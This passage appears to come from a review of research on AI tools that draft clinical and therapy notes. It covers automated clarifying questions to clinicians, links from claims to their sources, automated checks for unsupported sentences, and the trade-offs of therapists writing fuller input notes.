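If a detail exists only in the therapist's memory, the software can ask for it. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, built a system at Amazon that does this. American hospitals already employ specialists who send doctors questions about incomplete notes, and the system automates the exchange:

1. A model drafts the note from the transcript.
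2. It asks one question of up to 20 words about the most important gap, or stops if no question would help.
3. The clinician answers in up to five words.
4. The model updates the draft with the new information and leaves the rest alone.

The researchers had a model work out why drafts from 3,000 real visits lacked facts that were in the clinicians' own notes. About a third of the missing facts were only in the patient's chart, and another third were examination findings or measurements that nobody had said aloud. The researchers estimate that asking the clinician a short question could recover about 47% of the missing facts.

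On real visits, asking up to five questions only slightly raised the share of facts from the clinicians' notes that the drafts covered, from 46.9% to 48.8%. If the estimate is right, about 25 percentage points were recoverable, and the questions recovered about two. They helped more on simulated visits in which the researchers had replaced explicit facts with vague references such as "same as last time", raising coverage from 67.7% to 74.0%. Those transcripts are more like a scratch note, because the person who wrote "same as last time" knows what it means.

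Even these gains are a best case, since another copy of the model played the clinician and could look up the answers. A real therapist might be busy or misremember, and Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how long answering would take. They scored notes only for missing facts, so we can't tell from the study whether asking questions reduces the number of invented ones.

Questions can also do harm. About 8% of those asked about notes left the draft less complete. Across notes and billing codes, harm most often occurred when the model asked about something the draft had already settled. The simulated clinician replied that there was nothing new, but the model rewrote the text anyway and made it worse. Software could avoid this by leaving the draft unchanged after such an answer.

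For notes, yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact produced nearly all the benefit, which suits a therapist with only a few minutes between sessions. But a leading question could plant the detail it asks about. "Was the child too tired to continue?" invites a quick yes, so a neutral question like "How much help did the child need?" is better. The system's prompt includes an instruction not to assume any finding, drug or value that isn't in the transcript or draft.

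Searching the source more thoroughly can't supply facts that the source lacks. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) tested a program that maps the facts in a transcript and adds any that the draft lacks. The program recovered more of what therapists had written in their own notes, but mainly facts that were in the transcript. In a scratch note of five fragments, such a search would find little to add, and the details the writer left out would still be missing.

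### Showing where each claim came from

Software can also show the reviewer which part of the source supports each statement. A usability study for *Traceable Text* (2024) tested summaries with links from individual phrases to passages in the original. Readers with links answered questions about the texts faster and more accurately, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. The study used only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question, but it is the most direct evidence that links help people deal with invented content.

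Clinicians seem to like summaries that link sentences to their source notes. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 doctors and medical students read summaries of fictional charts and could click a sentence to open the source note at the closest match. They gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the study didn't measure whether they caught errors. Two of the three researchers work for Abstractive Health, a company in this field.

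Participants particularly liked being able to check only the important or unexpected statements. But invented details in records tend to be ones that everyone expects, so a reader who checks this way could miss most of them.

Software can also link a sentence to a note that doesn't support it. Parambath and colleagues' program labelled a sentence "verified" if its similarity to the closest source sentence was at least 0.70, on a scale where identical meaning scores about 1. But very similar phrases can make different claims, as "possible asthma" and "asthma" do. Copilot's sentence about the summer visit would probably link to "OT to follow up with summer visit", which would make the invented purpose, "to assess progress", look sourced. Linking individual phrases would work better, because "to assess progress" would have nothing to link to.

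The strongest trial of software that links claims to their sources is Gao, Balu and colleagues' *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Scout answers questions about a patient's chart and cites the original text for each claim. Twenty staff at Duke Health completed ten cases each, half with Scout and half with the ordinary record system. Tasks took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without, and blinded physicians judged the work about equally accurate both ways. Much of the time saved probably came from not having to search the chart, so the trial can't show what the links contributed.

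If the therapist typed or photographed a scratch note, the software could display the whole note beside the draft. It could also mark inferred claims in a different colour from stated ones. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested whether such marks change what clinicians correct.

### Automated checks before sign-off

A checker can compare the draft with the source and send only the doubtful sentences to the clinician. VeriFact and fact-list judging could both do this. Bedi and colleagues built CARE specifically for review. A model rates each sentence five times on how well the source supports it, and the software flags sentences whose average rating falls below a threshold. They used labelled examples to set the threshold so that no more than about 15% of documents should contain an unflagged unsupported sentence.

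Across five kinds of text, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Checking a consultation summary cost about three cents. In one printed example, CARE flagged six of 33 sentences, including the invented task for the nurse. Four of the six were false alarms according to the reference labels, but one of those four is a follow-up appointment that isn't in the doctor's stated plan, so its label may be wrong.

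A flag helps only if the clinician acts on it. In the 37 reviews with flags, clinicians changed or removed 56% of the unsupported sentences, compared with 47% in the reviews without. But they edited flagged sentences slightly less often than unflagged ones (51% and 58%), so the flags don't explain the improvement. The study was small, and the software didn't record whether anyone accepted or rejected a flag. A clinic could require the author to confirm or delete each flagged claim before signing, but every false alarm would add work. When Gao and colleagues manually checked a sample of Scout's output at Duke, most of the claims that an automated judge had marked as errors were in the chart.

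A checker for expanded notes also has to catch added details, not just missing ones. Poulett and colleagues' software expands short descriptions of hospital events into longer notes, a task very close to expanding a scratch note. Its checker checks that every detail of the event survives, and accepts extra detail as long as it is realistic and consistent. Their definition of "faithfulness" suits fictional patients, but in a clinic the same checker would accept the invented purpose of the summer visit.

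The examples in a checker's prompt also affect how tolerant it is. In one example from Fox and colleagues, a doctor says "heart sounds clear", the note reads "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs", and the example labels this as no error. Many clinicians would agree, but a model that learns from such examples may also accept other specific negatives that nobody stated.

### Fuller notes

KidsAbility's therapists left the model less to fill in by writing detailed notes, but this took up much of the time they had hoped to save. Kupferschmidt and colleagues report that therapists who normally wrote sparse notes, or none, began writing a second, polished set just for the software. These were often so close to a finished SOAP note that the model only had to format them.

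One therapist reasoned that if they were typing anyway, they "may as well just type it into SOAP format". Another stopped using the tool for perhaps half to three-quarters of their notes because they lacked the energy to fix its drafts. Fuller input didn't guarantee a complete record. A third therapist listed their recommendations explicitly, and both models left them out.

A linked patient record could supply identities and dates, which scribes invented in Fox and colleagues' audit, without therapists having to type them. But it can't supply what happened in the session, and old entries could lead the model to present last month's findings as today's.

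Therapists could also add only the details that the model would otherwise have to guess, such as who reported something and whether an action is planned or done. In the scissors note, "Mum" already identifies the speaker. The two extra words in "Loan pair next visit" would make clear that the loan is planned, and "with help" would clarify the part about cutting. Nobody has tested whether notes like these keep the time savings of sparse input, but they would take far less typing than a finished SOAP note.
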